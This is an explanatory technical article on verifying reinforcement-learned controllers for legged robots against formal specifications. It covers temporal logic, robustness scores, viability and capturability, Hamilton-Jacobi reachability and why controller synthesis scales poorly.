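# Verifying reinforcement-learned controllers for walking and other high-dimensional robots against formal specifications

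## What does it mean to verify a learned controller?

A robot's controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In a learned controller, this program is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Verifying a learned controller means proving mathematically that the robot under its control meets a precisely stated requirement in every situation the requirement covers. Such proofs are scarce for walking robots. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Olkin, Compton and Ames, 2026) describes reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, as the de facto method for making humanoid robots walk, and adds that stability analysis of the resulting controllers is lacking.

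### The robot and its controller as one loop

The Go2, a four-legged robot from Unitree with twelve motorised joints, is a convenient example because Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, give the full make-up of a walking controller they trained for it. The robot's *state* at one instant is the list of numbers that, together with whatever acts on the robot from then on, determines how it will move. Six numbers give the trunk's position and orientation (three each), twelve give the joint angles, and each of these eighteen has a velocity, so the *state dimension* is 36.

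The robot cannot measure all 36. Its own sensors do not report where the trunk is in the room, for example. What the controller receives is an *observation*: joint angles and velocities, the trunk's rate of rotation, and the direction of gravity relative to the trunk. Dao and Fern also feed in the walking velocity that the operator wants and the controller's previous output. The *policy* is the network that maps these inputs to a *command*. In this case it has three layers of 128 units, and fifty times a second it puts out twelve numbers, a target angle for each joint. A much simpler controller underneath turns each target into a motor torque by the rule

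torque = Kp · (target angle − actual angle) − Kd · joint velocity,

so that each joint behaves as if a spring pulled it towards its target and a damper slowed it down. The legs move, the ground pushes back, and a fiftieth of a second later the policy receives a new observation, which its last command helped to bring about. Policy and robot together form the *closed loop*.

Because the policy's inputs include its previous command, the 36 physical numbers alone don't determine what happens next. For any proof, the state of the closed loop must also include the twelve previous targets. Policies with a longer memory add more variables to the state. For example, the humanoid policies in *Blind Dexterity* (2026) take in a short history of observations and commands.

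A proof also needs a *model*, meaning equations or a simulator representing the robot's body and its surroundings. Olkin and colleagues write the model as a function F that gives the next state from the current state and command. When the policy supplies the command, the policy and model form a closed loop, which is a single rule that maps each state to the next. Verification proves properties of that rule, and how well the rule describes the physical robot is a separate question.

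### How training produces a policy

Training takes place in simulation and starts from a network with random weights. At each step the policy receives an observation and picks a command, with some randomness so that it tries out variants. The simulator computes the next state, and a reward function returns a number that scores the step. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that commands followed by more reward than expected become more likely. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to raise in its usual form, the expected value of

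r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The reward is a weighted sum of terms that engineers choose by hand. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used fewer than ten terms to train walking policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. The simulated robot earns reward for matching the requested velocity, for swinging its feet at the right height and for every step on which it has not fallen. It loses reward for tilting its torso, for extreme postures, for crossing its feet and for jerky commands. An episode ends as soon as anything other than a foot touches the ground. Seo and colleagues also shove the simulated robot every few seconds and vary its mass and friction, so that the policy can handle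 more than one body. Training took 15 minutes on a single graphics card. Dao and Fern ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for a total of 1.966 billion steps, or about fifteen months of walking at fifty steps a second.

Training produces a table of weights, about 40,000 for the Go2 policy, counting from the layer sizes. Nobody chose these numbers, and none of them stands for anything like "lift the left foot". Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, use the common term "black box" because looking at the network's structure does not explain its decisions.

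A high reward is also limited evidence that a policy never falls. It is an average, so a policy that falls once in ten thousand episodes can score almost as well as one that never falls, and slightly more accurate speed can make up the difference. Training also gives less weight to later rewards. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Dao and Fern use, a reward ten seconds ahead counts for less than a hundredth of an immediate one. The training objective doesn't require the policy to stay upright at every step of every episode.

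### Specification, verification, testing and synthesis

A *specification* is an exact statement of how the robot must behave, which the reward does not provide. The standard way to define one comes from the theory of computer programs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set. For a robot, the sequences are those that the closed loop can produce, and the specification defines which are acceptable. Engineers often write the specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things happen.

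In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) define the verification problem for learned policies as proving that, from every starting state in some set, the policy, acting in its environment, produces only behaviours that satisfy the specification. Such a theorem is specific to the starting set, the model of the environment, the policy and the specification, so it no longer applies if the policy is retrained or the starting set is enlarged.

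A toy loop with a single number for its state shows the pieces at work. Let x be how far a body leans, with 0 for upright and 1 for the largest lean that is acceptable on either side. Let u be the command, and let the model be

next x = a·x + u.

The constant a determines how the lean changes without any command. With a = 1 the lean stays the same, and with a > 1 it grows, as it does in a body that is tipping over. If a = 1 and the policy is u = −0.5x, then the next x is 0.5x, so the lean halves at each step. The specification is that |x| never exceeds 1 for any start between −1 and 1.

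*Testing* examines only some of a system's behaviours. When the loop starts at 0.8, it passes through 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, all of which are acceptable. A thousand such runs cover a thousand starting points out of infinitely many. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, Dijkstra said that testing is good at showing the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

*Verification* covers every behaviour the model allows. For the toy loop, the proof takes one line: if |x| ≤ 1, then |0.5x| ≤ 0.5, so no step can leave the permitted range. This proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves, so it is always true. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) applied the same method to programs with several processes running at once, which have far too many possible orders of events to test.

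*Synthesis* instead builds the controller from the specification. Suppose the policy must have the form u = −k·x. The closed loop is then next x = (1 − k)·x, and the specification holds whenever |1 − k| ≤ 1, or 0 ≤ k ≤ 2. Any k in that range gives a controller that is correct by construction.

Dijkstra wanted programmers to work in roughly this way, developing the proof and the program together. He thought it was a mistake to write the program first and look for a proof afterwards. Verifying a trained policy means doing what he advised against, because the network is already finished and its training did nothing to make a proof easy. Roboticists accept this disadvantage because the calculation that takes one line for the toy loop is infeasible for a machine with dozens of state variables and feet that keep striking and leaving the ground.

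### Two kinds of requirement

The range of k from 0 to 2 includes some useless controllers. With k = 0, the policy does nothing and the lean never changes. With k = 2, the body swings between 0.8 and −0.8 forever. Both controllers satisfy the specification because the body never leans too far, but neither brings it upright.

Lamport separated the two demands. A *safety* property states that something will not happen, and a *liveness* property states that something must happen. ("Safety" in this sense is a term of logic. It covers any ban, whether or not anybody could get hurt.) Alpern and Schneider made the distinction precise by looking at unfinished runs:

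- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a point after which no continuation could put things right.
- A property is a liveness property if every unfinished run, however badly it has gone so far, still has some continuation that satisfies it.

"The torso never touches the ground" is a safety property, and a single recorded fall refutes it. No finite recording can refute "the robot eventually reaches the door", which is a liveness property, because the robot might still get there. Adding a deadline, such as thirty seconds, turns this requirement into a safety property, because the failure is final once the deadline passes. Most practical requirements mix the two. For example, "stay upright until you reach the charger" means that the robot must not fall before it arrives and that it must eventually arrive. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split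 this way into a safety part and a liveness part.

An invariant proves safety, but proving liveness requires a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot do so forever. In the toy loop with k = 0.5, the size of the lean is such a quantity. It halves at each step, so from any permitted start it is below 0.1 after at most four steps.

### What a verifier's answer is worth

For anything larger than the toy loop, a computer program called a verifier has to find the proof. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists three possible results: the property holds, the property is violated, or unknown. A verifier is *sound* if it returns "holds" only when the property is true. It is *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property is violated. A *counterexample* is a specific case that violates the specification, such as a starting state from which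 the robot falls.

A safety argument needs a sound verifier, because an unsound one may accept a controller that lets the robot fall. An incomplete verifier wastes effort by failing to accept some good controllers.

Many sound verifiers trade completeness for speed through *over-approximation*. They replace the set of values that can occur, which may have a very complicated shape, with a simpler set that contains it. If every value in the larger set is acceptable, so is every value in the smaller one. But an unacceptable value in the larger set may be one that can never occur. In the toy loop, suppose a verifier records only that the lean x lies between −1 and 1 and that the command −0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges puts the next x between −1.5 and 1.5, which violates the specification. Reaching 1.5 would require a lean of 1 and a command of +0.5, but at a lean of 1 this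 policy's command is −0.5. The false alarm arises because the ranges don't record how the command depends on the lean. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses the usual name for such a false alarm, a *spurious counterexample*.

Tracking everything exactly would avoid the false alarm, but for neural networks this soon takes too much computation. In the common kind of network where each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, an exact method may have to treat the two cases separately for every unit. Landers and Doryab explain that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units.

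A controller is harder to verify than an image classifier of the same size because the classifier runs once per picture, while the controller runs repeatedly and each output changes its next input. Ten seconds of walking at fifty commands a second means five hundred passes through the network with the robot's mechanics in between, and any slack in an over-approximation carries into the next step. Checking the network by itself is easier but proves less. For example, one might prove that every joint target stays within the joint's limits, but the robot could still fall over.

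### From the strongest guarantees to the weakest

Manganaris and colleagues order the existing methods by how rich a specification each can handle, and they find that methods for richer specifications usually scale less well and require stronger assumptions about the robot. Discrete abstractions replace the continuous robot with a finite map of situations. They can handle almost any requirement about events in time, but the map grows so fast with the size of the system that the approach has drawn less attention than the other two. Reachability analysis handles a narrower class of requirements, chiefly reaching one set of states while avoiding another, and it scales moderately. Certificate functions are the most specialised, since they typically prove only that a system stays inside a region or settles towards a target, but Manganaris and colleagues rate them the most scalable of the three.

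Two other families of methods have weaker requirements but also give weaker guarantees. Run-time monitoring checks the robot while it operates and can stop it when something goes wrong. Falsification searches for a behaviour that breaks the specification, and it can work with simulators and networks too complicated for proof methods. Finding such a behaviour shows that the specification is false for that model, but if the search finds none, the model may still violate the specification.

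## How can walking be written as a formal specification?

Each of these methods needs an exact specification. "The robot walks without falling" is too vague because it doesn't specify what counts as a fall or how hard a push the robot has to withstand. Engineers have to settle such questions to write the requirement in temporal logic.

### Building the formula

*Linear temporal logic* describes a run as a sequence of steps. Its basic statements, such as "the torso is high enough", are true or false of a single state. "Not", "and", "or" and "implies" combine these statements, and four more operators specify when they are true. Manganaris and colleagues define "next p" to mean that p is true at the following step, "eventually p" that it is true now or at some later step, and "always p" that it is true from now on. "p until q" means that q becomes true at some point and that p is true up to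 then.

This logic has no measurements and no clock. *Signal temporal logic* adds both. Each basic statement compares a number computed from the state with a threshold, and each time operator can carry an interval in seconds. A specification for a walking humanoid might begin with the height h of its torso above the ground, in metres:

always (h ≥ 0.70)

A robot could meet this height clause while leaning dangerously, so a tilt clause limits the torso's angle from the vertical:

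always (|tilt| ≤ 20°)

Neither clause mentions walking. Let v be the robot's speed and c the speed the operator has commanded, both in metres per second. A recovery clause could then read:

always (push implies eventually within 0 to 2 s: |v − c| ≤ 0.2)

This looks right and is nearly worthless. At the instant a push begins, the robot is still moving at the correct speed, which satisfies "eventually" on the spot. Even without that loophole, a robot lurching back and forth could pass through the correct speed for a moment and meet the clause. The repair is to demand that the speed stay correct for a while, say one second:

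always (push implies eventually within 0 to 2 s: always for the next 1 s: |v − c| ≤ 0.2)

The specification joins the height, tilt and recovery clauses with "and". The thresholds are examples, and an engineer would have to choose the actual values for a particular robot.

### Scoring a run

Signal temporal logic can also grade a run. Its *robustness* score is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when the run violates it, and its size is the margin. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust-Locomotion-by-Logic*, set out the rules for computing it:

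- A comparison such as h ≥ 0.70 scores the value minus the threshold.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest score in its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose four measurements of the torso's height are 0.92, 0.85, 0.74 and 0.88 m. Their margins over 0.70 m are 0.22, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.18 m. The height clause's score is the smallest margin, 0.04 m, so larger margins at other times cannot make up for a small one. The score also means that any run whose height stays within 0.04 m of this one at every measurement satisfies the clause.

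The recovery clause nests an "always" inside an "eventually". Suppose the speed error, measured every half second from the start of a push, is 0.05, 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 m/s. For each starting time up to two seconds, the inner "always" takes the smallest margin over the following second. The outer "eventually" then takes the largest of these margins, 0.10 m/s, which comes from the second that starts two seconds after the start of the push.

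Joining clauses with "and" means comparing metres with degrees, so the choice of units affects the size of the combined score but not its sign. Measurements can also miss a dip between two samples. Finally, a score describes only one run, whereas verification has to cover all of them.

### When is a fall still avoidable?

The height clause detects a fall late, because the robot may have been unable to recover for some time before its torso drops below 0.70 m. Roboticists have therefore looked for conditions on the state that identify an impending fall earlier.

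Under the older conditions, a robot standing on level ground can stay still only if its centre of mass lies above the area its feet enclose, and a similar rule exists for robots in motion. *On the stability of walking systems* (Wieber, 2002) showed that these rules fail on stairs and slopes. Tipping over the edge of a foot also counts as unstable under the safety margins built on these rules, even though people tip over the toes of the rear foot whenever they walk.

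Wieber proposed *viability* instead. It is defined using a set of fallen positions, such as those in which something other than a foot touches the ground. A state is viable if the robot can continue from it without ever entering this set. The *viability kernel* consists of all viable states, and once the robot leaves it, a fall is certain.

The toy loop shows the difference between being upright and being viable. If the lean x grows by a fifth at each step and the command u is limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, then next x = 1.2x + u. The strongest correction just cancels the growth at a lean of 0.5, so the lean can be kept within its limit of 1 only if it starts between −0.5 and 0.5. These are the viable states. From 0.6, even the strongest correction at every step gives 0.62, then 0.644, and the lean passes 1 at the ninth step. The body satisfies the specification for the first eight steps,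 even though no sequence of commands could keep it within the limit.

Viability is a property of the robot and its motors, because it requires only that suitable commands exist. A particular policy may not produce them. For example, with u = −0.1x, the toy loop becomes next x = 1.1x, and the body falls from every start except exactly 0. Wieber therefore considers the largest set of states from which a given controller avoids a fall. This set lies inside the viability kernel, and it is the one that matters for verifying a learned policy.

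Wieber considered both sets probably impossible to compute for real walking machines. The kernel can be found for very simple models, however. *Viability, task switching, and fall avoidance of the simplest dynamic walker* identifies it for a walker controlled only by how hard it pushes off at each step.

*Capturability* is narrower than viability and easier to calculate. A state is N-step capturable if the robot can stop within N steps. A robot that can stop safely can avoid falling, so capturable states are viable. But a robot might be able to keep running without being able to stop within N steps, so some viable states may not be N-step capturable.

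The standard calculation treats the robot as a *linear inverted pendulum*, a single mass that moves at constant height z on top of a weightless leg. If x is the horizontal position of the mass relative to the foot, gravity pushes it away from the foot with

acceleration = ω²·x, where ω = √(g/z).

The solution has a part that grows like e^(ωt) and a part that decays like e^(−ωt). The growing part is proportional to x + v/ω, where v is the speed at the moment the foot lands. It is zero when x = −v/ω, which puts the foot a distance v/ω ahead of the mass. The mass then slows to rest directly above the foot. *Capturability-based Pattern Generation* (2018) describes this *capture point* as the place where the robot should step to stop.

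For a mass at a height of 0.9 m, ω is √(9.81/0.9), or about 3.3 per second. If the mass is moving at 0.5 m/s, the capture point is 0.5/3.3, or about 0.15 m, ahead of the centre of mass. If the foot lands only 0.10 m ahead, the mass passes over it and speeds up again, so the robot needs another step.

A specification based on capturability rejects some states from which the robot could have avoided falling, though perhaps only a few. *The Boundaries of Walking Stability* (2018) reports that in simple walking models, a robot that can avoid falling can usually also reach its target motion in two steps. This is less certain for machines with heavy legs and limited motors, and the paper calls it only a possibility for real bipeds.

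### Specifications that robots have used

Zhaoyuan Gu's work on Cassie, a two-legged robot, expresses these ideas in both logics. *Toward Robust, Contact-Aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (Gu, 2026) describes the linear temporal logic version, which samples the robot's state once per step, when its centre of mass passes over the supporting foot. It divides the position of the centre of mass into three ranges and its speed into four, separately for forward and sideways motion. Counting which foot is on the ground, this gives 288 combinations, a few of which represent steady walking. Whenever the robot is not walking steadily, it must return to steady walking within two steps.

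The formula gives a yes or no for each sequence of steps. Gu found this too coarse, because it doesn't distinguish a comfortable recovery from a narrow one or identify the least bad option when no full recovery exists. Gu and colleagues therefore turned to signal temporal logic. Their formula requires that at some time during the last planned step, the mass passes over the foot with its position and speed inside a region with eight boundaries. Every foothold must also lie between the edges of the treadmill. They call recovery a liveness property, though its deadline makes it a safety property. From a state that meets the recovery requirement, the pendulum model can stop within three steps, which connects the formula to capturability and so to viability.

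Cassie's controller in this work uses an optimiser rather than a learned policy, searching fifty times a second for the motion with the highest robustness score. Gu tested it in 432 simulated trials, with pushes of 80 to 400 newtons from twelve directions at four points in the stride, and it withstood larger pushes than the controllers compared with it. The physical robot recovered from sideways pulls of up to 130 newtons, sometimes by crossing its legs. The formula covers only twelve numbers, the positions and velocities of the centre of mass and the swinging foot, while Cassie has 20 degrees of freedom, so the robot can still fail to follow a plan that satisfies the formula.

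*Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (Harnack, Lüth and colleagues, 2023) specifies the pattern of walking rather than its outcome. Its simulated walker has two straight legs, and its state is four numbers, the angle and angular velocity of each leg. Each number is either positive or not, which makes sixteen sign patterns, and a normal step passes through only four of them. The swinging leg starts behind the vertical and moves forward past it. The supporting leg then passes the vertical, and the swinging leg starts to move back towards the ground. When the foot lands, the legs swap roles and the cycle repeats.

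The walker received a reward of +1 for staying in this cycle or entering it and −1 otherwise, and was trained 15 times for 500,000 steps with each of four reward designs. Combining the cycle reward with a reward for moving forward produced the longest walks. The cycle reward without the forward reward gave the most consistent results. The description gets harder to write as joints are added. The Go2's 36 physical state variables have 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, sign patterns, and nobody has a list of the ones that make up good walking.

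### Letting a language model draft the clauses

In *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) wrote signal temporal logic formulas by hand for Barkour, a four-legged robot from Google, covering safety, speed and the timing of the feet. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (September 2026), the same group had GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 write the formulas from a description of the task and the grammar of the logic. The models left blanks in place of numbers, as in "always, the centre of mass is at least this high".

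The thresholds came from recordings of controllers that already walked well, with 50 runs for each of three gaits. A formula stayed in the specification if its median robustness on these recordings was not negative. This filter is lenient, because a formula can stay in even if the expert controllers violate it in almost half of the runs. Because the thresholds came from recordings, they describe what the experts did, which may not be what a user would accept.

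The group turned the surviving formulas into rewards and trained a policy on each set. They compared these policies with one trained on their own handwritten formulas and one trained on reward code that GPT-5.5 wrote directly, a method known as Text2Reward. They ran all tests in simulation, with 20 ten-second runs at each of nine speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 m/s. The table shows how many speeds each policy succeeded at when the formulas or code prescribed a gait.

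| Source of the reward | Stayed up | Held the commanded speed | Showed the prescribed gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten formulas | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| GPT-5.5 formulas | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Qwen 3.6 formulas | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Text2Reward code | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The drafts were usable, but the human-written specification was better. The benefit of using logic is also less clear than it appears from the table. With no prescribed gait, the Text2Reward policy held every speed, while the policy trained on Qwen's formulas fell at 1.6 m/s and above.

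The time operators contributed little. Each "always" covered a window of recent steps, and the Qwen policy with prescribed gaits did best with a one-step window. With a window of 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, its success at holding the commanded speed dropped from 100% to 27.8%. Atasever and colleagues suggest that a long window keeps penalizing the policy for an old mistake, which makes it harder to learn which command caused it. A clause with a two-second deadline would need a window of 100 steps.

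### Is specifying the easy part?

Balance is easier to specify than to achieve, and three lines of logic capture most of what people mean by staying upright. But the three lines given earlier contain a serious mistake. If the operator commands 0.5 m/s and nobody pushes the robot, a robot that stands still satisfies all of them. The recovery clause has to apply after every new command as well as after every push. Manganaris and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot that must "always periodically return to the charging station" can comply by never leaving it.

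The specification must also limit what the surroundings can do. No robot withstands every push, so no controller can satisfy a specification that allows any push. Specifications are therefore usually written as "if the surroundings behave like this, then the robot behaves like that". Gu's linear temporal logic version assumes that pushes arrive only as the robot's mass passes over the foot, and at most once in two steps. Real pushes can come at other times, so Gu added a separate mechanism to deal with them. Limits can also be easy to overlook. When Gu tested Cassie on a treadmill that jerked sideways and back and forth, the only failure came when the recovery needed more room than the treadmill had. Narrow limits make a proof easier to obtain but less useful, and choosing them requires knowledge of the place where the robot will work.

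The training reward cannot serve as the specification either, even when engineers derive it from one. Atasever and colleagues add up separate scores for safety, speed and gait, so safety can still be traded for speed. Because training works better with smooth functions, they also replace the minimum within each group of clauses with a weighted average that gives more weight to lower values. This average is never below the minimum, so it can give a passing score even when a clause is broken. Suppose the lowest of the four torso heights had been 0.66 m instead of 0.74 m, which breaks the height clause by 0.04 m. With the sharpness of the weighting set to 10, the average of the four margins is +0.014 m, a passing score. Gu and colleagues use a different smooth formula, which always gives less than the true minimum. This makes it sound, but it also fails some good runs. At the same sharpness,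 it gives the original, acceptable heights a score of −0.016 m.

A policy can earn a high reward while behaving in a way that nobody wanted. In the tests without a prescribed gait, the policy trained on GPT-5.5's formulas kept the robot upright and held its speed in every run. At 0.3 m/s, however, rapid leg movements made the robot's body bounce. The researchers could see this on video, but their success measures did not capture it. An engineer could add a clause against bouncing, but would have to notice the problem first.

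Household tasks are much harder to specify than balance. Every clause in signal temporal logic has to compare a number computed from the state, such as torso height, with a threshold. Nobody has a formula in terms of positions and velocities for "the shirt is neatly folded" or "the kitchen is tidy", and two members of the same household may disagree about whether either is true. Manganaris and colleagues note that specifications become harder to define as systems become harder to model, and that abstract or geometrically complex ideas call for more expressive logics than those in common use. Gu used formal specifications for Cassie's balance, but taught humanoids to handle bulky or soft objects, such as a yoga ball and a pillow, from human demonstrations because such contact-rich behaviour is difficult to specify. Engineers can still write clauses for parts of these tasks, such as a limit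 on how hard the robot may squeeze, but a robot can obey that limit without folding the shirt.

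## Why is it hard to derive a controller from the specification?

In principle, a specification and a model of the robot are enough to produce a controller. *Dynamic programming* works backwards from every way of failing to find the states from which the robot can still succeed and the commands that make it succeed. A laptop can do this for a pendulum, but for a humanoid the calculation in its basic form is too large for any computer.

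### Working backwards from a fall

In the toy loop from the discussion of viability, a lean of x becomes 1.2x + u at the next step, where the command u is between −0.1 and 0.1, and |x| must never exceed 1. The strongest correction gives a next lean of 1.2x − 0.1, which is within the limit only if x is at most 0.917. A body that leans further than this hasn't fallen yet, but it will at the next step, so the limit must be tightened from 1 to 0.917. Repeating the calculation with the tighter limit gives 0.847, then 0.789, and the values approach 0.5, the edge of the viable states. The same calculation gives the controller, which in each viable state uses any command that leads to another viable state.

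The method can also allow for pushes. Suppose a push can change the lean by up to 0.05 in either direction at each step. With the worst push, the next lean is 1.2x − 0.1 + 0.05, and the limits converge to 0.25, which halves the set of viable states.

For a robot that moves continuously, the time step shrinks to zero and the calculation becomes a differential equation, the *Hamilton-Jacobi equation*. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, present it as a game between the controller and the disturbances. Let g(x) be the margin by which state x avoids a fall, so that it is zero or negative once the robot has fallen. Let V(x, t) be the smallest margin from time t to the end of the period, assuming the best possible commands and the worst possible disturbances. If f(x, u, d) is the rate at which the state changes under command u and disturbance d, then as long as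 the worst moment lies ahead,

∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) = 0.

Here ∇V lists how fast V changes with each state variable. V can never exceed g, since the smallest margin can't be larger than the present one. In the model, the robot can avoid a fall from every state where V is positive, and the best command is the u that gives the maximum. If V is zero or negative, no controller can guarantee that the modeled robot stays up.

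### Counting the cells

Computers usually solve this equation on a grid, storing a value of V for each cell of the state space. With ten cells per dimension, an n-dimensional state space needs 10^n cells. A humanoid such as the Unitree G1 has 29 joint angles and six numbers for the trunk's position and orientation. Including their velocities, its state has 70 dimensions, so the grid would need 10^70 cells.

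| System | State dimension | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 100 |
| Quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) | 12 | 10¹² |
| Go2, four-legged | 36 | 10³⁶ |
| Humanoid with 29 joints | 70 | 10⁷⁰ |

A grid with ten cells along each of the humanoid's 70 dimensions has 10⁷⁰ cells. A computer that processed a billion billion cells per second would need 10⁵² seconds to go through them once, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The grid is also coarse, since each cell covers 10° of a joint that can turn through 100°. Halving the width of the cells in every dimension would multiply their number by 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹.

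This exponential growth is called the *curse of dimensionality*. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five dimensions, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) gives the same figure. Faster computers barely raise this limit, because with ten cells per dimension, a thousandfold speed-up adds only three dimensions. Neural networks can approximate V in higher dimensions, but then someone has to bound their errors. Chen and Tomlin found an exact method for systems that split into parts that don't affect each other. A legged robot doesn't split like this, because swinging one leg moves the trunk and with it every other leg.

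The usual response is to apply the method to a much simpler model. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026) steered a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve motors, through a course with poles, a slope, a low overhang and slippery ground. Their four-dimensional model contains only the trunk's x and y position, heading and forward speed. Computing the solution on a grid of 70 × 70 × 40 × 5 points took about seven hours. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of points, adding one dimension with 70 points would increase it to about three weeks, and adding two would increase it to almost four years.

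A separate controller, either a learned policy or one that used an optimiser, did the walking. Borquez and colleagues treated every difference between the planned and the actual motion as a disturbance of at most 0.5 m/s. The physical robot reached the goal without a collision in all ten trials with each walking controller, despite people pushing and dragging it. In simulation, with added disturbances of 0.4 m/s, 19% of the runs that reached the goal hit an obstacle on the way, partly because the total disturbance sometimes exceeded the assumed bound. The guarantee covers where the robot goes and assumes that the walking controller keeps it upright.

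### No motor holds the body up

The high dimension of legged robots would alone make it hard to derive a walking controller, and two other features make it harder. One is that legged robots have fewer motors than degrees of freedom. A robot arm bolted to a table has a motor for every joint, so a controller can give each joint any acceleration within the motors' limits. Engineers use this freedom to cancel the arm's complicated mechanics and control each joint as a separate, simple system.

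A walking robot is *underactuated*, meaning it has fewer motors than independent ways of moving. The G1 has 29 motors and can move in 35 independent ways. No motor acts directly on the other six, which are the movements of the trunk through space. The legs can only press on the ground, which pushes back. The ground can't pull a foot down, and friction limits how hard it can push sideways.

A foot that lies flat without slipping can serve the same purpose as the table. The ankle motor can then push the body forwards or backwards, but only gently, because too much torque tips the foot onto its edge. To correct a larger lean, the robot has to take a step. If a step takes half a second, a policy that issues 50 commands per second will issue 25 before the foot lands. A command may make a fall unavoidable even though it looks harmless for that half second.

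### Every footfall changes the equations

The other feature is contact with the ground. *Models, Feedback Control, and Open Problems of 3D Bipedal Robotic Walking*, by Grizzle, Chevallereau and colleagues, describes models of two-legged robots as *hybrid*, meaning they combine continuous motion with sudden switches. While one foot is on the ground, one set of equations applies. When the other foot lands, the impact changes the joint velocities almost instantly, the legs swap roles and a new set of equations applies.

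Each set of equations is a *mode*. A robot with four feet, each on or off the ground, has 16 modes. If a foot on the ground can also slip, there are 81. A humanoid has 256 modes, even without slipping, if each of the four corners of each foot can be on or off the ground. The computation required by the algorithm of Borquez and colleagues grows with the square of the number of modes, on top of its exponential growth with the state dimension. Planning ahead multiplies the possibilities. If a four-legged robot lifts or lands one foot at a time, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of ten such changes.

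Contacts also defeat methods that improve a plan by small adjustments. Raising a foot by another millimetre usually changes nothing, but at one particular height it determines whether the robot trips on a step or clears it. Pang, Suh and colleagues (2022), in *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models*, list the difficulties that contact creates for model-based methods. There are too many contact modes, and the gradients, which should show how to improve the plan, jump or become enormous. The problem is also non-convex, so a plan that no small change can improve may still be far from the best one.

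### What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theory rules out an algorithm that avoids the explosion for every system, but not one that avoids it for a particular robot.

A *hybrid automaton* is a model with a finite number of modes, each with its own equations, and rules for switching between them. Borquez and colleagues note that determining exactly which states such a system can reach is in general *undecidable*, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every hybrid automaton. This is because hybrid automata can imitate a general-purpose computer, and no program can predict in every case whether a computer will ever reach a given state. This doesn't rule out approximate answers, a proof for one robot, or algorithms for restricted classes. For example, the question is decidable for timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks.

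Deciding whether a system is stable can be hard even without contacts. A system is stable if it stays near its resting point after any small disturbance and eventually returns to it. Amir Ali Ahmadi proved in 2012 that deciding this is *NP-hard* for systems of differential equations in which every term is cubic. If an algorithm could always decide it in a time that grew only polynomially with the size of the equations, it could also be used to solve thousands of scheduling and routing problems in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. For linear equations, a routine calculation is enough. Ahmadi's theorem is about the worst case as the number of variables grows, so a given robot may be easier. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to robots, because their equations contain sines, cosines and impacts.

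### Building a walking controller that is correct by construction

The most direct attempt to derive a walking controller from a specification began with MABEL, a two-legged robot. Jessy Grizzle's group at the University of Michigan had written rules for when MABEL should switch between a handful of basic motions. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Paulo Tabuada on program synthesis for cyber-physical systems*, Tabuada, a control theorist, recalls that Grizzle and Aaron Ames came to him frustrated that their robots walked well on flat ground but had serious trouble on uneven ground. The rules were common sense, but nobody could predict how they would affect the robot's motion, and a small change could produce completely different behaviour.

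MABEL eventually walked over rough ground without tripping. Ames, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) report in *First Steps toward Formal Controller Synthesis for Bipedal Robots* that graduate students spent many hours adjusting the conditions for each switch, and had to test the whole set of rules again after every small change to the software or hardware. The three researchers wanted to calculate the rules instead. The US National Science Foundation funded their project from April 2013 to March 2017, according to CPS-VO's *Correct-by-Design Control Software Synthesis for Highly Dynamic Systems*.

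Their method starts with a *finite-state abstraction*, which divides the robot's continuous state space into a finite number of boxes. For each box and each command, a program computes every box the robot might be in after a short time. This defines a two-player game in which the controller picks a command and the environment then picks one of the boxes that command might lead to. A controller that wins whatever the environment picks satisfies the specification.

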